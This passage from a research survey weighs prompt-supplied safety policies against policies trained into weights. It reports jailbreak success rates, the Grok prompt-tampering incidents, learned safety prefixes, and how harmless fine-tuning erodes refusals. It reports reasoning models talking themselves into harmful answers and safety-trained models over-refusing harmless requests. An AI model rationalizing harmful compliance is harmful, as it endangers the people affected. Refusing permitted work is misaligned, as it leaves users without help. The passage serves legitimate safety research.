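s = (1 − R) × (0.3 + 0.7b)

Here R is 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and b is the share of relevant behavioral rules that the answer satisfies. A children's story that breaks one safety rule scores 0, however good it is otherwise. A safe story that satisfies half the behavioral rules scores 0.65, and a safe refusal that satisfies none scores 0.3.

Most of the 33 models averaged below 65%. To improve on this without retraining, the researchers developed Align3, which inserts the rules into a model's reasoning in three steps:

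1. The model plans a helpful answer under the behavioral rules.
2. Near the end of its reasoning, it revises the plan under the safety rules.
3. It checks the result against all the rules, then answers.

Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, scored 51.03% without reasoning (946 tokens of output on average), 57.32% with its ordinary reasoning (1,550 tokens) and 62.92% with Align3 (1,832 tokens). A rival method that generated and revised fifteen answers used 21,583 tokens and scored 58.76%, so the order in which the model considers the rules evidently matters more than how much it writes.

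This is weaker support for prompts than it first appears, because even with Align3, almost 24% of Qwen3-14B's answers broke at least one safety rule. The best model by far was GPT-5-chat, at 82.14%, and the researchers attribute its lead largely to OpenAI's safe-completion training. All the models had the rules in their prompts, but the one that applied them best had also learned a safety policy in its weights.

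### If someone omits or edits the prompt

A policy in the prompt disappears with the prompt, which is the obvious objection to this approach. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) measured the effect by giving three guard models content to check without any policy. The models mostly labeled everything safe, and their F1 scores, which had ranged from 27% to 57%, fell below 6%.

Edits to the prompt can be as damaging as omissions. In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without asking anyone, telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" after another unauthorized edit. Whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

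Supporters of prompts would treat this as a problem of access control. The provider can put the policy in a platform layer that customers cannot edit, and require a second person to approve every change. They would also point out that users caught the February edit because xAI let them read the prompt, and that the company reversed it immediately. Tampering with weights leaves no sentence for anyone to notice. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. (Whether publishing a safety policy also helps attackers is a separate question.)

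These measures protect the policy only on a hosted service whose owner wants to keep it.

### Long policies and small models

A model can also have the whole policy in its prompt and still not apply it properly. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalyzed reports written by 24 model configurations that had been given lists of keyword instructions. The models followed 92% to 100% of the instructions when given ten, but only 7% to 69% when given 500. A safety policy is easier to follow in one respect, because only a few of its rules usually apply to any one request.

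*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule that a conversation had violated, using actual policies. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when added exceptions and conditions brought the average policy to about 29 rules, and 12.9% when the policies were rewritten in invented terminology. The average conversation violated about six rules and a single mistake failed the case, so these figures understate how often a model would correctly decide to block something. But exceptions are common in real policies (the car-theft rule has one), and models often applied an exception because of a single phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

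The usual reply is to give the model less to read at a time. OpenAI recommends 400 to 600 tokens per policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, although the model can handle about 10,000. In *SafePyramid*, having the model judge one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's exact matches on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. But this required about 29 calls per conversation instead of one, and the researchers had already organized the relevant context for each rule, which an operator would have to do for its own policy. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 on the harder policies, at extra cost.

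Small models have more trouble following a supplied policy. On SpecBench, Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' scores without reasoning rose from 30.74% at 0.6 billion weights to 52.47% at 32 billion. Li and colleagues tested whether small guards were using the policy by taking content that violated a rule and deleting only that rule, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B's verdict changed 64% of the time, and 82% when the model reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B's changed only 36% of the time, although Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) had built the guards in *DynaGuard* specifically for user-defined policies. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points.

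Supporters can answer that better training fixes this. Li and colleagues trained a guard on varying lists of rules so that it could not memorize them, and compressed most of its reasoning into ten internal steps that produce no text. With four billion weights, it averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about eleven times as fast as the Qwen3 model that reasons in words. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in image guards, which often recognized risky pictures but did not follow a changed policy, and reduced it by training on paired borderline cases. Sreedhar and colleagues needed only 500 training examples to reach 0.864 on custom policies. All of these remedies change the weights, but a developer can apply them once, and the next change to the tracker rule still requires only new text.

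## The case for keeping safety instructions in the prompt after training

A developer who has trained a safety policy into the weights can still put all or part of it in the system prompt. Supporters of doing both argue that the two copies fail in different ways. If a request about car theft arrives without the system prompt, the model can still apply the trained policy. If a new scam appears that was not in the training data, the trained policy may fail, but an operator can add a sentence about the scam to the prompt the same day. The prompt may also help when a customer's fine-tuning damages the trained policy. PTST ("Pure Tuning, Safe Testing"), a recipe based on this idea, leaves the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adds it at deployment.

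Opponents reply that a well-trained model already follows the rules. Repeating them uses up context and makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

### When a second safeguard helps

Suppose that training alone lets through 10% of harmful requests and that a safety prompt alone would let through 20%. Suppose also that the model gives a harmful answer only when both safeguards fail. The combined failure rate is then

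- 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 if the failures are independent
- 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10 if every request that defeats the training also defeats the prompt

If the prompt and the training fail independently, the prompt prevents four out of five of the harmful answers that training would have let through. It prevents none if it fails on every request where training fails, even though it is just as effective on its own in both cases.

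Most real cases should lie in between. If a and b are the separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, the combined rate is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here that is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6%, nearly three times the rate for independent failures.

The prompted policy and the distilled policy are likely to fail together in some cases because the model uses the same weights to follow both. A jailbreak that gets the model to play a character without rules may defeat both. Failures should overlap less when the cause affects only one policy, such as a missing prompt or a gap in the training data.

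Researchers can estimate the overlap by running the same attacks with and without a safety prompt. The ASR with the prompt, divided by the rate without it, is roughly the share of training's failures that the prompt also misses. (This assumes that adding the prompt doesn't turn safe answers into harmful ones.)

### Adding a short safety prompt to trained models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, ran this kind of comparison on small chat models with up to eight billion weights. They applied six jailbreak techniques, including role-play, forced openings and poetic disguise, to 520 harmful requests. They used a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, to check whether the answers were safe. They tried two safety prompts, each two sentences long. The role prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and the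 task prompt made safe answers part of its task.

The table gives the ASR for five models. The last column is calculated from the first and second.

| Model | No safety prompt | Role prompt | Task prompt | Share of failures the role prompt also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.6% | 19% |
| Qwen-7B | 21.0% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 26% |
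| Pangu-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 33% |

The role prompt stopped about two thirds or more of the attacks that had succeeded against each model's training. This is good evidence for keeping a safety prompt on small models that face familiar attacks, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the techniques came from a fixed list and weren't adapted to the prompt. The effect on over-refusal is also unclear, because the XSTest refusal rate the researchers list for each model doesn't show how many more harmless questions each prompt caused it to refuse.

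### Adding examples to the prompt

Operators often include few-shot demonstrations in a prompt, short sample exchanges that the model can imitate. The fourteen conversations in Anthropic's 2021 prompt are an example. Wang and colleagues added three exchanges to each safety prompt, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. They concluded that examples strengthen a role prompt but weaken a task prompt.

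Their explanation has two parts. First, they treat the model as inferring from the context what kind of assistant it is meant to be, so safe examples reinforce the role of a safe assistant. Second, a model distributes a fixed amount of attention across its context, so examples leave less for the task instruction. But the second effect should weaken a role prompt too. The researchers argue that coming first protects a role description, yet the task instruction also came at the start of the system prompt.

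The results support only part of Wang and colleagues' conclusion. On the main benchmark, the reported average gain of about two percentage points for the role prompt leaves out the reasoning model, while the reported losses for the task prompt include it. With all five models included, ordinary examples raised the role prompt's safe rate by 0.1 points and refusal examples lowered it by 0.9. Across all four benchmarks, they report small average losses for every combination, from 0.6 to 4.0 points, with wide variation around those averages.

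Individual models could lose much more. On Qwen-7B, the task prompt had cut the ASR from 21.0% to 3.5%, but adding three harmless general-knowledge exchanges raised it to 24.7%, higher than with no safety prompt. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B became less safe with every combination of prompt and examples. An operator who adds examples for some other purpose, such as showing the right format, should test the safety prompt again.

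### The cost of repeating the rules

A safety prompt also affects harmless requests, which far outnumber harmful ones on most services. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a safety prompt makes the model refuse 5 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 2 points more of the harmless ones. Over a million requests, the prompt stops 50 harmful answers and causes about 20,000 unnecessary refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are about biological weapons, but probably isn't if they are about car theft.

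Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that safety prompts mostly change how readily models refuse makes this objection more serious.

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety found a similar but not identical pattern. It compared a DeepSeek reasoning model that had little safety training with RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with additional safety training. It tested each model with no prompt and with every combination of three prompt styles (a few sentences, eight principles, and thirty lines of rules), for a total of eight configurations per model.

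Every prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of harmful requests. The best configurations came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate and refused about half as many harmless requests on a hard set and a fifth to a tenth as many on an ordinary one. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the harmless requests in the hard set, and the prompts had much less effect on its over-refusal. In a further test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, safety prompts increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

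The commercial models did refuse more with a safety prompt, as opponents expect, but the worst over-refusal came from training. The comparison between the two small models is rough because they were built on different base models, the hard set had only 50 questions, and results varied considerably over three runs.

An operator can also write a prompt that discourages unnecessary refusals. Anthropic does this in the prompt for claude.ai, its consumer chat service. The online comparison *Claude Opus 4.7* marks one such passage as new in April 2026. The passage tells the model to help by default and decline only when there is "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". The same prompt also contains strict rules on weapons and child safety, which push the model toward refusing some requests.

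The more of the policy the operator repeats in the prompt, the more context it uses, so one compromise is to include only the rules the model failed to learn in training.

### What Anthropic keeps in Claude's prompt

Anthropic trains its Claude models for safety and still gives them a system prompt of several thousand words on claude.ai, including many instructions about safety. Developers who use the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) don't get this prompt automatically. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt "further strengthened" the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt, both in single requests and in longer conversations.

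Anthropic also uses the prompt to fix weaknesses left by training. It found that responses from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a more capable model, had become worse in some respects when users discussed suicide and self-harm, and that there was room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic reports that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed these problems. But a company using the model through the API gets the same weights without those updates, unless it writes similar instructions itself.

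Anthropic can revise a model's prompt after release. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page with the prompts in English, gives three versions of the prompt from July 24 to November 9. On October 30, Anthropic added a rule on over-the-counter medicine for children. The model should take the dose from the product's label and not give a number from memory if it cannot find the label.

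The same update added three instructions about people in distress. The first tells the model to put the person's wellbeing ahead of completing the task. The second tells it that if it suspects a mental health crisis, it should express its concern directly, without asking safety assessment questions. The third tells it not to echo a person's feelings in ways that reinforce negative emotions. This last instruction was already in the June prompt for Fable 5, which Anthropic reproduces in *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). The November version kept all these additions and mainly changed the guidance on voting.

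Anthropic also removes safety instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The new prompt no longer had explicit rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as a ban on inviting them to keep talking. It still ruled out advice on doses of illegal drugs but added referrals to three harm-reduction websites.

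The largest addition was a ban on reproducing song lyrics, poems and passages from books. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence.

A blog post on earlier versions of the system prompt, *evolution of claude system prompts*, reports that Anthropic also dropped a rule about distrusting users with questionable intentions. The sections on refusals and wellbeing remained.

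When a line disappears from Anthropic's published prompts, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic had trained the behavior into the weights, found the line useless or changed its policy. The published prompts are incomplete, so the line may also have moved elsewhere. Willison found that Fable 5.1 could still describe rules for ending abusive conversations after they were gone from the published text. According to the model's output, the rules came from a separate block of instructions for that feature.

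The Opus 5 prompt describes a reminder that Anthropic can attach to a user's message to help the model keep to its instructions in a long conversation. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect a single copy of the instructions to be enough. Anthropic's practice supports keeping some safety text in the prompt, especially for recent problems. It gives much less support to repeating every rule, because the comparison with the API tested the claude.ai instructions as a whole.

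### Learned prefixes

A safety policy can also be supplied as a learned prefix, or soft prompt, which is a middle form between readable rules and changed weights. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra embeddings placed before the user's request. Training adjusts these numbers directly and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the embeddings need not correspond to any words.

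Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, proposed distributing such prefixes as safety updates between major model releases. Their prefix takes the place of 50 tokens. In a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003% of the number of weights in the model.

1. Start with the embeddings of a short written safety instruction.
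2. Collect answers from a safer model, the teacher.
3. Adjust the prefix until the original model, with the prefix in place, tends to give the teacher's answers.
4. Continue with pairs of answers, making the teacher's safe answer more likely and the original model's unsafe one less likely.

This method transfers the behavior of a safer model into something that works like a prompt, unlike context distillation, which transfers the effect of a prompt into the weights.

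To test refusals, the researchers used three models that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, which made them likely to comply with harmful requests. They submitted 320 requests from HarmBench and had Llama Guard 3 classify the answers. The ASRs were:

| Model | No prefix or safety prompt | Written safety prompt | Learned prefix | Safer teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion weights | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
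| Mistral, 7 billion | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

They also tried three kinds of jailbreak: an attacker model that kept rewriting its request, an optimized string of tokens added to the request, and ready-made templates. All three succeeded every time against the original models, with or without the written safety prompt, which is the case of complete overlap in the earlier probability example. None of the three succeeded against the models with learned prefixes.

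This is evidence against relying on a short safety prompt when the weights offer little protection. It is weaker evidence against adding one to a well-trained model, because such a model would have stopped some of the attacks on its own.

The prefixes' perfect scores also call for caution. All the HarmBench requests were harmful, so the scores don't measure over-refusal. The answers from the prefixed model and its teacher also had exactly the same perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another model, so the answers may have been largely the same stock refusals.

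A separate experiment on toxic language did measure the effect on general ability. The researchers sampled several continuations of each opening text and counted the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. With Llama 2, 92.5% of openings did so without a safety prompt, 83.1% with a written one and 18.3% with a learned prefix. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.1%. With Aya-23, a multilingual model, the prefix cut the toxic rate from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

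Combining prefixes reduced toxicity less than using a toxicity prefix alone. On Llama 2, the toxicity prefix alone left a toxic rate of 43%. When Arif and colleagues averaged it with a prefix for gender bias, the rate returned to 100%. The rate was 83% when they placed a second prefix after the first, and 58% when they trained one prefix on both problems in turn, with some of the original toxicity examples mixed in. An operator can add a written rule about GPS trackers after one about car theft, but learned prefixes for the two rules might interfere with each other.

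Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, used prefixes for a different reason. A phone may not have enough memory to run an assistant and a guard model together. Adding a guard to a Llama model with one billion weights raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 71% to 99%, but more than doubled the computation per token.

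The researchers trained a prefix of 100 embeddings to make a single model behave like that pair. Training encourages the model to keep answers the guard judges safe and to replace those it judges unsafe with a stock refusal. Because the guard judges the answers, nobody has to label the requests.

One version of the method minimizes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If p is the distribution of responses from the guarded pair and q is the distribution from the model with the prefix, then for any score φ between −1 and 1

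|average of φ under p − average of φ under q| ≤ 2 × TV(p, q)

If the distance is 0.03, for instance, the average scores can differ by at most 0.06. The guarantee covers only requests where the distance is known to be small, so it doesn't rule out a new jailbreak.

On HarmBench, this version improved safety by about 20% for models with two and three billion weights. On a collection of jailbreaks, the gain was a little over 5%. This version needed less than 10% more computation and less than 1% more memory. In tests on a phone, the larger model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 52.2% to 49.6%, and its score for following instructions fell from 58.4% to 53.5%. The model that supplied the training judgments and the model that scored the results both came from the Llama Guard 3 family, so they may have missed some of the same failures.

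Alfarra and colleagues also found prefixes more effective than LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added inside the model, when both used the same number of parameters. Arif and colleagues found LoRA slightly better at reducing toxicity when it had about 200 times as many parameters as the prefix.

Auditors cannot read a learned prefix as they can a written policy, and a policy team cannot edit it, so each new rule requires more training. As with an ordinary prompt, anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the prefix out. Training also fits the prefix to a particular set of weights, so later fine-tuning might make it less effective. Prefixes look most useful for an urgent repair or a small device, where a few megabytes are much easier to distribute than a new model.

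### Where the three views part

The disagreement between supporters of distilled policies, supplied policies and a combination of the two comes down to these factual questions:

- **How much of a distilled policy survives later fine-tuning?** If an ordinary customer's training removes most of it, the weights cannot be the only safeguard.
- **Does a safety prompt still work after that fine-tuning?** If the model loses its habit of obeying system prompts along with the policy, keeping both adds little.
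- **Does the training method matter?** Policies taught through example answers, reasoning or RL may last for different lengths of time, in which case evidence about one says little about the others.
- **Does policy text in the context help an attacker, and can an operator keep it secret?** If the text reveals useful gaps, a second copy of the policy could make some attacks easier.
- **Which arrangement best resists adaptive attacks at the same rate of over-refusal?** A fair answer requires the same model, the same policy and equally determined attackers.

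## What fine-tuning does to safety held in the weights

A customer who fine-tunes a model on insurance letters can change which requests it refuses without meaning to. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can have this unintended effect. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues describe how training on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, weakened models' safety. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning usually weakens safety more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how it could disable some of the safety behavior in OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models.

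Later studies found the same effect with narrower tasks. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on grade-school math, movie reviews or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety from math training even with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They then gave the models harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer was unsafe, and tested general knowledge with MMLU.

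| Model and training | ASR before | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

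The LoRA version of Llama after 5,000 examples is a more realistic danger than the model in the first row, which has the most dramatic result. The LoRA version lost only three points on MMLU, so a customer would think it works, yet it gave harmful answers to almost half of the harmful requests. No customer would deploy the first-row model, because its MMLU score of 28% is close to guessing on four-option questions.

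Not every fine-tuning run does this. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of the same Qwen model on grade-school math and measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of only 3.6% over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Their judge counted any answer that did not open with a refusal as a successful attack, so it probably missed few successes. Guo and colleagues used different data, training settings and test requests, any of which could explain the different results.

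### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits this idea to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues, who found safety concentrated in the first few output tokens. Once a model has begun to refuse or to help, it will most likely continue.

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer after opening with a refusal, but does so 90% of the time after any other opening. If it opens with a refusal on 95% of harmful requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. Nearly all of Alpaca's answers start by doing what the user asked. If training on them cuts the share of refusal openings to 20%, the ASR rises to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, although nothing else about the model has changed.

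Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Before the Alpaca training, they gave one copy of Llama extra safety training on 256 examples and another on 10,000, which lowered the ASR to zero in both. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7% in the first copy and 59.6% in the second. When they forced every answer to begin with a short apology, without changing any weights, the rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. An operator couldn't use this as a defense, since harmless questions would get the apology too. The first copy also still answered about a third of the harmful requests, so the opening words are not the whole explanation.

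These copies also show that a perfect safety score is weak evidence that a model's safety will last. The copy with 256 extra safety examples started at zero and ended up worse than the original model, which had started at 6.2%.

### Small changes that later training overwrites

Safety training comes late and uses little data compared with pretraining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists two explanations of why fine-tuning weakens safety, both of which build on this. Wei and colleagues traced safety to sparse regions of the weights, which later training could easily disturb. Ji and colleagues described an "elasticity" that pulls a fine-tuned model back toward the behavior it had after pretraining, because the pretraining dataset was so much larger. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites an old skill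 that the new data never exercises.

If safety depended on a small set of weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should protect it. Kim and colleagues tried this on a safety-trained Llama 2 model:

| Share of weights frozen, chosen for relevance to safety | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |

Freezing weights helped, but almost a fifth of attacks still succeeded when half of the weights were frozen. Safety in this model was evidently spread over many more weights than a sparse region would contain.

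Researchers have also attributed some of the loss of safety to particular training examples, because a few harmless ones change the weights in much the same direction as harmful data would. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples that did this least. Training the original Llama model on them still produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.7%, and a second selection method gave 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A fine-tuning service could therefore reduce the damage by screening its customers' data, but could not rely on screening alone.

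### The model still recognizes a harmful request

Guo and colleagues argue that a model can still identify harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning makes it less likely to refuse them. In their account, the model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training connects those representations to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection, which they call safety routing, in the last layers of the network.

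Part of their evidence concerns sensitivity. For a block of weights, let g be the gradient of the log probability of a correct refusal, meaning the direction in which small weight changes raise that probability fastest. Averaging over N harmful requests gives the matrix

F = (1/N) × sum over requests of g gᵀ

Its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly refusals respond to a small change in the most sensitive direction. After 100 Alpaca examples, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. The rise may be more a symptom than a cause of the loss of refusals, because the model had just stopped refusing, and the gradient of a log probability tends to be larger when the probability is low.

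The researchers also measured which words each layer favored. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. A high figure is expected here, because the final layer's state determines the next token almost directly.

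The repair results are more convincing evidence that safety knowledge survives fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful, so it must have kept most of that knowledge.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a similar result in models that other developers had trained to reason about math, science or code. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, with a low threshold of 2 for counting an answer as harmful. But when asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models correctly labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

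These models often justified harmful requests in their reasoning before complying. When asked for a strategy for stealing customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the user hadn't said so. Reasoning like this preceded roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In one model with seven billion weights, adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%.

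### Why safety rebounds

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for how fast fine-tuning changes a model's safety. The full version adds up effects over every token position and every pair of training example and test request, weighted by how similarly the model treats them. A simpler case shows the idea. Assume that training on a token affects only that token's score, and that safe and unsafe answers have no next tokens in common. One step of supervised fine-tuning then changes s, the probability that the answer will be safe, by about

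η × s(1 − s) × [ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ² ]

Here η is the training step size and pᵢ is the share of the training data in which token i comes next. The probability of token i is aᵢ among the model's safe answers and bᵢ among its unsafe ones.

The first sum is the driving force. It is positive if the training data resembles the model's safe answers, negative if it resembles the unsafe ones, and near zero if it resembles neither. The other two terms are the rebound force, which doesn't depend on the new data's content. Raising one token's probability has to lower the others, and the tokens the model favored most lose the most. A model that nearly always answers safely therefore drifts toward unsafe answers, and does so faster if its safe answers are all alike.

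Suppose that s is 0.95 and that the training data is unrelated to safety, so the driving force is zero. Let unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings, which makes Σ bᵢ² equal to 0.1. If every safe answer opens with the same word, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound force is

−0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.945

With four equally likely safe openings, Σ aᵢ² is 0.25 and the force is about −0.23, a quarter as strong.

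The factor s(1 − s) makes the erosion slow at first. In the single-opening example, safety falls less than a tenth as fast at s = 0.99 as at s = 0.5. A model could therefore pass a safety test early in fine-tuning and fail one later.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction that safety training is less durable when its data is narrower. They trained Llama and Gemma models on four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles, then trained them further on a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset. Compared at equal levels of safety, the models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster. Models trained to misbehave also rebounded, returning to normal after a few training steps on harmless data.

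The theory also predicts that a model should relearn safety faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training leaves a trace after the behavior is gone. In the experiments, longer original training led to faster relearning, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' repair with ten examples. But Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in models of this size, so they describe the experiments only as consistent with the theory. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they leave open whether it holds at industrial scale.

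### Safety data that resembles the customer's data

Hsiung and colleagues studied how the original safety data relates to the customer's data. They suspected that fine-tuning would more easily disrupt safety learned from examples similar to the customer's task.

The researchers built chat models from Llama 2, adding 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples to the general training data. They chose examples whose internal representations in the model were either the most or the least similar to those of a customer's task. They then fine-tuned each model on that task, which was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The harmfulness score is the share of HEx-PHI requests whose answers a moderation model classed as unsafe.

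In all eight comparisons on these harmless tasks, the models with dissimilar safety data ended up safer, by about 3 to 10 percentage points. The largest gap, 10.33 points, was in the model with 13 billion weights after fine-tuning on SAMSum. It scored 80.33% with similar safety data and 70.00% with dissimilar data, where a lower score is safer.

That gap overstates the difference in durability. Before fine-tuning, the models with similar safety data already gave harmful answers to an average of 16.67% of harmful requests, compared with 10.33% for those with dissimilar data. Fine-tuning raised those rates by about 64 and 60 points, respectively. Even the models with dissimilar data were unsafe afterward, giving harmful answers to about 70% of harmful requests.

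Two simpler measures had larger effects. Using all 7,700 safety examples instead of the 5,000 least similar ones lowered the 13-billion-weight model's score after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 70.0% to 53.3%. In the smaller model, making safety examples 3% of the SAMSum training data lowered the score from 35.7% to 2.0% without making its summaries worse.

If the finding about similarity holds for narrower subjects, the car-theft rule would be most at risk when a customer such as a locksmith fine-tunes the model. The locksmith's harmless questions about keys and alarms look much like the requests used to train the rule into the model.

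### Protecting safety by limiting the weight update

Some defenses restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights. Kim and colleagues developed one, WSR-Tune, after freezing weights worked poorly in their first test. They reasoned that freezing had worked poorly because safety was spread over so many weights. WSR-Tune therefore rewrites each weight matrix in different coordinates that concentrate most of the safety behavior in fewer numbers.

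1. Run harmful requests with safe refusals through the model and record the inputs h to each weight matrix W.
2. Collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix H, and find the main directions in which they vary by factoring HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ.
3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU, so that each column of W̃ corresponds to one of those directions.
4. Measure how strongly each entry of W̃ affects the loss on the safety data, and freeze the top 10%.
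5. Fine-tune the remaining entries on the customer's task.

They tested it on Llama 2 chat models fine-tuned on grade-school math. The attack success rate is an average over plain harmful requests and three jailbreak methods, again scored by a judge that looks for refusal phrases at the start of the answer.

| Model and training | ASR | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
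| 7 billion, freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| 7 billion, WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| 13 billion, ordinary fine-tuning | 10.0% | 45.9% |
| 13 billion, WSR-Tune | 1.4% | 49.6% |

On the smaller model, WSR-Tune cut successful attacks by two thirds and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Most of the reduction in attacks came from freezing alone, since the new coordinates lowered the ASR by only another 2.3 points and accuracy by another 1.4 points. The new coordinates mattered more in the earlier test on a safety-trained Llama 2 model, where freezing 10% left an ASR of 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones. On Qwen and Gemma, ordinary math training had done so little damage that there was hardly any room for improvement.

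The success rate also varied by type of attack, which the average doesn't show. With WSR-Tune, the smaller model refused every plain harmful request, but 18% of persuasion attacks still worked.

LoRA also restricts the update, but on Llama its protection largely disappeared as the training data grew. A hosted fine-tuning service can impose such defenses on its customers, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights. PTST changes only the prompt, not the training method.

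### What happens to a distilled policy

The models in these studies had general safety training, mostly on example answers or human preferences. Few published studies measure the safety of a model that was trained further after a written policy had been distilled into its weights.

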